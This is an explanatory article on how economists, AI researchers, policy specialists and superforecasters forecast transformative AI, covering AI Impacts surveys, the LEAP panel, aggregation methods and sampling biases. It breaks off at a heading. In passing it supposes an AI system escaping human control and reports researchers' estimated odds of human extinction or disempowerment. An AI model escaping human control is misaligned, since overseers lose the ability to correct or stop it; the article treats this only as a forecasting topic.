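# Expert forecasts of transformative AI from outside the safety community, and how to test transformative against gradual views

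## What counts as a transformative forecast, and who counts as an outside expert

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate whether, and when, artificial intelligence will change human society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The best-known forecasts come from the heads of AI companies and from researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Many of these forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years. Economists, university computer scientists, policy analysts and people with a record of accurate forecasting have also given numerical estimates, mostly in surveys, and they generally expect less change or expect it later.

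People who hold the transformative view expect AI to change society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution within roughly a decade. Most of them expect this because they think AI systems will take over much of AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next.

People who hold the gradual view expect AI to have large effects that spread over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did. They argue that firms, regulators and workers adopt new tools slowly, however fast the tools improve in the laboratory.

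### The events people forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the researchers checked, traces the term *transformative AI* to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This comparison conveys scale but doesn't set a date for judging whether the change has happened, and historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began.

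Forecasters who want a measurable definition use economic growth instead. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, written when he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive growth" as growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual modern pace. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

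The growth threshold covers fewer cases than the comparison with great historical ruptures. An AI system that overturned the military balance between states, or that escaped human control, would rank among those ruptures even if growth that year was ordinary. So a forecaster can consistently give 30% growth a very low probability and transformative AI a much higher one.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) describes what a system can do, regardless of how society uses it. Loosely, it means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but exact definitions differ widely. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work", while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents to think of systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

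AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times, uses two stricter terms in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* arrives once machines could take over every occupation completely. In 2023, researchers' median dates for the two were 69 years apart, although the terms sound nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

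The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the term HLMI in older work, but for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' numbers. A forecast date for HLMI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

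To see the differences, suppose that next year a company sells an AI that can do any computer-based job at the level of a competent professional. It has no body. An hour of its work costs somewhat more than an hour of an accountant's, and in most countries a licensed human must still sign audits, prescriptions and court filings.

This system is probably AGI under the phrase in OpenAI's charter, although an opponent could point to the valuable work done on building sites and hospital wards. It is not AGI under Field's definition, because it performs like a competent professional and does not match the best scientists. It fails AI Impacts' test for HLMI for two reasons: it cannot do physical work such as bricklaying, and it costs more than the people it would replace. Full automation of labor is even further off, as long as plumbers and nurses do things that no machine can.

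Nobody could tell whether the system is transformative AI by examining it, because that depends on its effects. It would be transformative if a million copies sped up research enough to remake medicine, energy and the next generation of chips within ten years. If firms needed thirty years to reorganize around it, it would not be, or not soon. A narrower AI that did only AI research and drug design would fail most definitions of AGI but might still remake the economy.

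Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, when people put it into widely used products, and when society measurably changes. Computer scientists typically forecast the first, and economists typically forecast the change in the economy. So one person's "AGI by 2030" and another's "no major labor impact until 2045" can both come true. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definitions, often still reach very different conclusions.

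### How to read the numbers

A checkable forecast has an event, a date and a number. The simplest form gives the probability of an event by a date, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2030.

Another common form is the median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2040 may also see a 15% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 25% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, so her median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2040.

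Quantiles show how uncertain a forecaster is, which the median alone does not. A 25th-percentile forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and the median is the 50th percentile. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey, known as LEAP, in which panelists typically give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for any quantity that can vary continuously. When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the experts gave typical answers of 9%, 18% and 28%.

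A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2050. Her conditional median is 2050, but her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Reporting her median without the condition would make her seem to predict AGI for 2050, when she thinks it unlikely by then.

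Conditional forecasts are still useful because they can show why forecasters disagree. Two economists may predict different growth for 2050 because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Asking both to forecast growth assuming very capable AI shows which reason applies.

Surveys also have to combine many people's answers into one. Most report the group median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by date. If four of nine forecasters say 2030, one says 2045 and four say 2080, the group median is 2045, even though only one of them gave that answer. Nine forecasters who all said 2045 would produce the same median.

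The split group's median is also unstable. If one person moves from 2080 to 2030, five of the nine say 2030 and the median drops by fifteen years. Replacing one invitee could have the same effect even if nobody changed their mind.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues report them for questions in which panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the scenarios' medians need not add up to 100%. An average of 25% may mean that every panelist gave 25%, or that a quarter of the panel was certain and the rest saw no chance. Looking at the spread of answers as well helps distinguish these cases. Across LEAP's early questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

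### The people who forecast

Perhaps no one is an expert on this subject. Karnofsky argues that no job or credential makes a person one, because the question draws on machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics, the history of technology and probability. He objects in particular to relying on AI researchers alone, which he likens to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting its consequences. Surveys address this problem by including several groups that each have part of the relevant knowledge.

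Most surveys before LEAP relied on published AI researchers, usually people with papers at the large machine-learning conferences. They know the technology at first hand but have no special training in how economies absorb it. Economists have that training but lack first-hand knowledge of the technology. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues recruited highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of American economists, and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI.

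Policy and national-security specialists mostly work at think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Governments ask them for advice, which is a reason to know what they expect but not evidence that they forecast well.

Superforecasters are chosen for accuracy. Most of those on LEAP ranked in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters are the only group here with a proven record, but they earned it on elections, wars and treaties, mostly over short periods. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

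The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, presents its panel's medians alongside dated statements from leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI). These statements are hard to compare with survey answers. In August 2025, for example, Hassabis expected something one could reasonably call AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years", but his statement included no probability or rule for deciding whether he was right. Lab leaders also have money and reputation at stake in the answer.

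Safety researchers have spent more time than most thinking about when transformative AI might arrive. But many entered the field because they already thought powerful AI might come soon, so their short timelines are not only a result of their work.

### Why "outside the safety community" is hard to apply

The label "policy specialist" doesn't show whether an expert is an outsider, meaning someone who is neither a safety researcher nor a lab leader. Of the 339 experts in LEAP's first three rounds, 119 worked on AI policy. Their most common employers included Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, but also GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI; Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI trends; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They also included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and AI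 Now, whose staff are better known for criticizing the power of AI companies today.

Murphy and colleagues tried to measure the overlap by tagging anyone with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied many of AI safety's people and much of its money. The tag was deliberately broad, covering people who endorse the movement, people whose employer has ever had funding ties to it, and people whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Even so, it applied to only 14% of the experts they set out to survey, compared with 28% of those who responded, presumably because people close to the safety community are more interested in the subject.

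The authors then gave the tagged respondents less weight, bringing their share down to 12%, and found no meaningful change in the aggregate results. That is reassuring about LEAP's headline figures. It does not make the tag a good definition of an insider, since a researcher with no interest in the movement counts as affiliated if a foundation tied to it once paid part of her employer's budget. (LEAP itself received money from Open Philanthropy, so its own staff would qualify.)

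Of the three practical ways to draw the line, sorting by employer is the easiest to check and repeat. But it puts a university professor who works full-time on AI safety outside the community, and a sceptical economist at GovAI inside it. It also goes out of date as people change jobs. Murphy and colleagues reassigned some panelists for this reason, including a computer scientist they had found through an academic paper who turned out to work at an AI company.

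Sorting by research topic catches the professor, but the boundaries of safety research are unclear. Work on making image classifiers robust may or may not count, depending on who draws up the list, and a scholar who writes papers against the idea of existential risk is working on the same topic as those who defend it. The method also misses people who share the safety community's expectations but work on something else.

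Many academics outside the safety community probably hold views close to those of safety researchers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" an average of 1.86, against 3.18 for academics. That gap is about the same as the standard deviation of all the answers (1.31), so many individual academics must have given answers close to the safety researchers' average. The figures are rough because only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and the safety group's averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people.

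Sorting experts by their stated beliefs avoids guessing their views from their job titles. Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and had read little safety research. In the other, people expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and put more weight on precaution. Safety researchers were more common in the second cluster, but profession did not determine a person's cluster.

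Belief, though, is the worst of the three criteria for finding out what outside experts forecast, because it is circular. If a researcher defines outsiders as people who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous, the finding that outsiders expect slower progress follows largely from the definition. Employer and topic are better for this purpose, provided that the researcher fixes the rule before seeing any forecasts and reports whether the result holds under the other criterion.

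In a contest between the transformative and gradual views, by contrast, the organizers have to sort people by what they believe, so an economist who expects explosive growth belongs on the same team as a safety researcher who does.

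## What published AI researchers forecast

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time. People who cite the results usually give a single year, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but that year depends a good deal on how AI Impacts words its questions and combines the answers.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

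In 2023, AI Impacts tried to survey every researcher it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents. Adding the other four venues probably changed the results little, because according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the NeurIPS and ICML researchers in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the sample as a whole.

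Each respondent sees only a randomly assigned subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two sets of answers has to come from the questions rather than the people.

AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of two question formats. Half are asked how many years it will take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half are asked how likely HLMI is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, even though someone with settled beliefs would express the same expectations in either format. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

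Both formats produce three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. For an event t years from now, the gamma density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three points exactly, so the curve passes near a person's answers and not always through them. It also reaches 100% in the end. A respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive therefore gets a curve on which it does arrive, only very late.

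AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year. If three respondents' curves give HLMI an 80%, a 40% and a 15% chance by 2040, the combined curve gives it 45%. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%, which can be some way from the median respondent's answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gives 100 years as the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation, whereas the averaged curves put it 120 years away. (Part of that difference presumably comes from the respondents who filled in probabilities, since they never gave a year for the median to include.)

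The combined curve is an average, so it can hide disagreement. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 survey could mean that most researchers gave it a small chance, or that one in five gave it a 50% chance and the rest gave it no chance.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

The table shows the year in which the combined curve reached 50% in each survey.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
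|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then dropped by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Sampling noise can't explain a drop this large, and neither can the two question formats, since AI Impacts used both in both years. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay, and on average researchers expected them only one year sooner. Researchers already expected most of these tasks in less than a decade, which left less room for a large shift, but they still seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than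 about the tasks that lead to it.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, twenty-one months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. When they answered, none of the respondents had seen the AI models released in 2025 or 2026. The 2042 date therefore reflects opinion in late 2024 and should not be presented as what researchers think now. Opinion had been moving towards earlier dates, so a survey today might well produce an earlier one, but this is a guess. Numerical forecasts from people who have seen the newer models have to come from other groups, such as the LEAP panel, which answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters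 Update Their AI Timelines*).

Whether researchers hold the transformative view depends on what they expect to happen after HLMI, as well as when they expect it to arrive. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. So the typical respondent expected change on a transformative scale eventually, but over a period closer to what the gradual view predicts.

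### Why full automation comes so much later than HLMI

If occupations are bundles of tasks, full automation of labor shouldn't come after HLMI. Researchers nevertheless expect it much later, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why.

The earlier questions probably explain much of the gap between the forecasts for full automation and HLMI. Before respondents give a date for full automation, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too, so they have a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reach the main question. Respondents who forecast HLMI aren't asked these questions first and have to picture "every task" in the abstract. The gap has been at least 56 years in all four surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

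The warm-up affects the forecasts, but it is unclear which date to believe. Working through real jobs may make respondents think harder, in which case the HLMI dates are too early. Or naming the hardest job may make them focus on a single exception and give a date that is too late. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first and checking whether their dates change.

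The wording also differs in that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who feared a world war or a ban on AI could reasonably give a later date for full automation. But this accounts for little of the gap unless researchers thought such a disruption very likely. Suppose they saw a 10% chance of something that would stop AI for good. Their forecast for full automation would then reach 50% when the HLMI curve reached about 56%, which is probably a few years after 2047 and long before 2116.

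Slow adoption is a more interesting explanation, because the two dates would then express the gradual view that capable machines will arrive by mid-century and the economy will take another seventy years to adopt them. Both questions include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". However, AI Impacts had people think aloud while testing the questions, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions that some respondents may have forecast adoption anyway.

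The occupations that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated suggest that slow adoption wasn't the main reason. Computer and mathematical jobs came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the natural and social sciences with 77. A firm could hand a programmer's work to software without new buildings, new machines or a change in the law, so slow adoption would be an odd reason to put programmers last. Respondents seem to have picked jobs they thought were intellectually hard, and perhaps jobs like their own. Health care came third with 56 answers, and slow adoption may have played a part there. The list also counts against another idea in the preprint, that people think of physical work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks. If that were so, we would expect builders and electricians near the top.

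A harsher reading is that researchers have no settled view about dates this far away, so small changes in wording change their answers a lot. The factor-of-two difference between the question formats supports this, as does the forecast for full automation, which moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics, three years longer than to beat people at every task. Those two forecasts may be consistent, though, because people haven't solved those problems either.

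The answers do follow patterns, though. In every survey, respondents who filled in probabilities gave later dates than those who filled in years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a separate 2019 survey of people including some of the 2016 respondents, found no significant difference overall from the 2016 results. Similar groups of respondents give similar answers to the same wording unless something in the world has changed.

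This makes the surveys much more useful for tracking changes in opinion than for predicting when HLMI will arrive. The 50% date in the 2023 survey ranged from 2040 to 2116, depending on the question. The earlier dates are better known partly because AI Impacts leads with them. In its announcement of the previous survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts acknowledged that the headline figure was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

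There is still some reason to prefer the HLMI dates. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. But each researcher judged only their own area, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

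### How good or bad they expect the outcome to be

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,704 researchers to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Mostly good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly bad | 18% | 15% |
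| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The mean probabilities for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are about double the medians because a minority of respondents gave those outcomes very high probabilities. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asks directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in several wordings. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. For December 2024, Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% to the most general wording, up from 5%, and a mean of 18.3%. The rise in the median is a fair comparison, but the mean isn't comparable with the 9% in the table, which comes from a different question.

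In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is almost certainly the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes as 53% larger than its own 2023 survey, or about 4,250 people. Respondents answered in their own words, so their answers show which concern came to mind first. This result can be consistent with the figures above, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance while worrying more about something that is already happening.

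AI Impacts' own results fit this pattern. When it asked in 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making false information easier to spread. Fewer than half did so for a powerful AI with badly set goals. So there is little reason to conclude from the 3% figure that researchers dismiss existential risk, or from the 10% median that they think about it much.

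### Whether current methods are enough

A researcher can doubt that current methods will produce AGI and still expect AGI soon. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its original training. This is a much lower bar than HLMI, because the system doesn't have to be cheaper than people or do physical work.

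About 52% of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods would be enough. Yet 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Those three groups make up about 66% of the sample. Since 66% and 52% add up to more than 100%, at least 19 of the 103 respondents believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or at most five years away. Perhaps they expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

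With 103 respondents, the poll's percentages could easily be off by ten points even if the sample were random, and there is no sign that it was. The poll can't establish that researchers' forecast dates have changed since 2024, but it does show that their doubts about current methods don't reliably predict their timelines.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its surveys, 17% replied in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Those who fear AI may be more likely to reply. After the 2023 results came out, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Published criticisms included Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

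AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that either sample is representative. The design of the 2023 survey is a better defence. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants, which gave people without strong views a reason to answer too. About 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome would still have been 5%.

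The most convincing evidence that the 5% median isn't driven by people already worried about AI comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest, which roughly caps the share of safety researchers in the sample. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among those who had thought about it a little or very little.

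This check has limits. Many people choose round numbers such as 5%, so the median can stay the same even when opinion shifts considerably. The mean would be a more sensitive test. More importantly for forecasts of transformative AI, the check covers answers about extinction, not dates. People who are excited about AI progress might also be more likely to reply, and leaving out respondents interested in AI's social effects wouldn't necessarily remove them.

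The known biases in the sample push the forecast dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, according to Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Their absence is a flaw in a survey of the whole field, but it is closer to an advantage for learning what researchers outside the leading labs expect.

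## What a mixed panel of experts forecasts

AI Impacts surveys one profession and draws up a new list of people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP to survey several professions and question the same people repeatedly. When an average changes, the institute can check whether panelists changed their minds or different people answered.

### How LEAP works

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed the panel roughly once a month, asking five or six forecasting questions each time. It completed eight of these "waves" in the first eleven months and plans to continue for at least three years. The first wave covered general AI progress, the second covered science and medicine, and the third covered adoption. Later waves covered robotics, economic effects and geopolitics. Wave 9 covered catastrophic risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major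 Risks from AI*.

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twelve of the experts had appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had taken part in the institute's earlier studies and worked hard on them, so they are probably more attentive than an ordinary polling sample.

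More than half of the computer scientists and about four-fifths of the economists are professors. Only 20 of the 76 members of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group is less connected to the leading labs than readers might expect from its name.

LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey they complete. AI Impacts also pays its respondents, but LEAP adds prizes for accuracy. It awards these using proper scoring rules, under which forecasters maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. This incentive is presumably weaker for questions about 2040, because the answers are so far off. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes too. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

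Few people agree to do this much work. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 completed a survey, or about 7%. (Panelists could also recommend colleagues, which presumably accounts for most of the other experts.) Industry staff were the hardest to recruit, at between 3% and 4%. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute originally set out to survey but only 8% of those who answered the first wave, so the institute gives their answers about twice the weight. This corrects their share of the panel, but the lab employees who answered may still differ from those who didn't.

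### What the panel expected in 2025

The table gives the median expert's forecasts from the first three waves, which the panel completed between June and the autumn of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | not reported |
| US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | not reported |
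| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion | not reported |

These are large increases from a low base, but they would leave the economy far from transformed by 2030, because more than four-fifths of American work hours would involve no help from generative AI.

The forecast for work hours may be too low because the institute showed panelists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. People tend to adjust from the first number they see, so panelists who had seen 4.1% might well have forecast more than 18%.

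### How much the experts disagree

The median says little about how far apart the experts are. A quarter of them expected AI to assist with 9% of work hours or less in 2030, while another quarter expected at least 30%. Each expert was also unsure of their own forecast. To compare disagreement with uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's quantiles and combine all the distributions into one. They then split its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

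total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

Here μᵢ is the mean of expert i's distribution and σᵢ² is its variance. The first part comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the second from disagreement between experts.

Suppose there are only two experts. One expects a value around 10% and the other around 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of their variances is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from 20%, so the variance of the means is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

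LEAP's experts are close to this example, with 49% of the variation in their forecasts coming from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. So even if someone knew which expert was right, about half of the variation would typically remain. The split also depends on how far ahead the experts are forecasting. For work hours, their own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but only 53% for 2030, with disagreement accounting for the rest.

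In their written explanations, experts who expected fast progress mostly extrapolated recent trends, such as the steady gains from larger models and the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Many added that AI would speed up its own improvement, which is the central argument of the transformative view.

Experts who expected slow progress pointed to shortages of energy and training data, or thought AI needed a new kind of architecture. Others argued that even powerful AI would change the economy slowly. One compared the economy to world shipping. If shipping grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now. Similarly, when AI speeds up most kinds of work, the work it can't speed up holds back the rest. The expert thought there might be thousands of such bottlenecks, most of which nobody would notice until AI had sped up the work around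 them.

Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. In the second wave, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

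Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial, while those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase more strictly. Many experts with low forecasts also pointed out that the prize committee waits at least two years after publication before making an award, which would make a prize by 2027 nearly impossible however good AI became. But the question was about solving a problem, not winning the prize for it. Two experts with the same expectations of AI could therefore give very different forecasts. The institute discarded another question from these waves, on the use of AI in schools, because so many panelists had misunderstood it.

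### Whether profession makes a difference

LEAP found little sign that economists are more skeptical of rapid AI progress than other experts, or that people in the AI industry are more inclined to expect it, although both groups have those reputations. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

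This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Each group has only about 60 to 120 members, whose answers vary widely, so the comparisons could easily miss a moderate difference.

The participants may also not be typical of their professions. Many of the economists study AI or attend conferences about it, and people who thought the subject overblown had less reason to join. Most of the industry group works outside the five companies named above, so the comparison can't show whether staff at the leading labs expect more from AI than others do. It does show that profession is a poor guide to expectations among people interested enough in AI to answer a monthly survey about it.

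Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of the forecasts. In most of the others, superforecasters expected less progress. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. The main exception was medicine, where superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

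### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

One number from the first wave got more attention than it deserved. The institute had written three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that took an experienced person a working day in 2025. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-quality novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario falls in between.

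The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. When Murphy and colleagues released the results in November 2025, they described these figures as the chance the average expert gave each scenario, which the institute had not asked for.

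A panelist's answer to this question can be far from the probability they give the scenario. Suppose one panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10% will choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

A second panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but he thinks a quarter of his colleagues are easily impressed and will call it rapid. He also answers 25%, so readers can't tell his answer from the first panelist's, even though he gives rapid progress no chance.

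Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The descriptions ran to several pages, and after reading them it would have been natural to just write down how likely each scenario seemed. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had done this. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions, and we don't know how many panelists answered each one.

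Critics pointed this out soon after the release, and by early December the researchers had corrected the report and their public summary. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Two of the researchers also defended the question, speaking for themselves and not for the institute. They wanted to reward accurate answers, but in 2030 there will be no official record of whether progress was "rapid". A vote of the panel at least gives them a result they can score. Asking about the vote also means that a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still make an honest and useful forecast of how everyone else will vote.

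That is a good reason to ask panelists to forecast the vote, but it doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question of their own probabilities. The institute could have asked for those first, without scoring them, and then for a forecast of the vote, roughly as one critic proposed.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that this might raise panelists' expectations. The researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. They added that some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. Both replies are reasonable, but the first doesn't rule out the effect that worried the critics, because people can understand that "slow" includes a standstill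 and still be influenced by the description.

The researchers were right that their main conclusions don't depend on this question, which was one of 18. But the 23% should not be quoted as the probability that experts give to rapid progress.

### When the panel expects AGI

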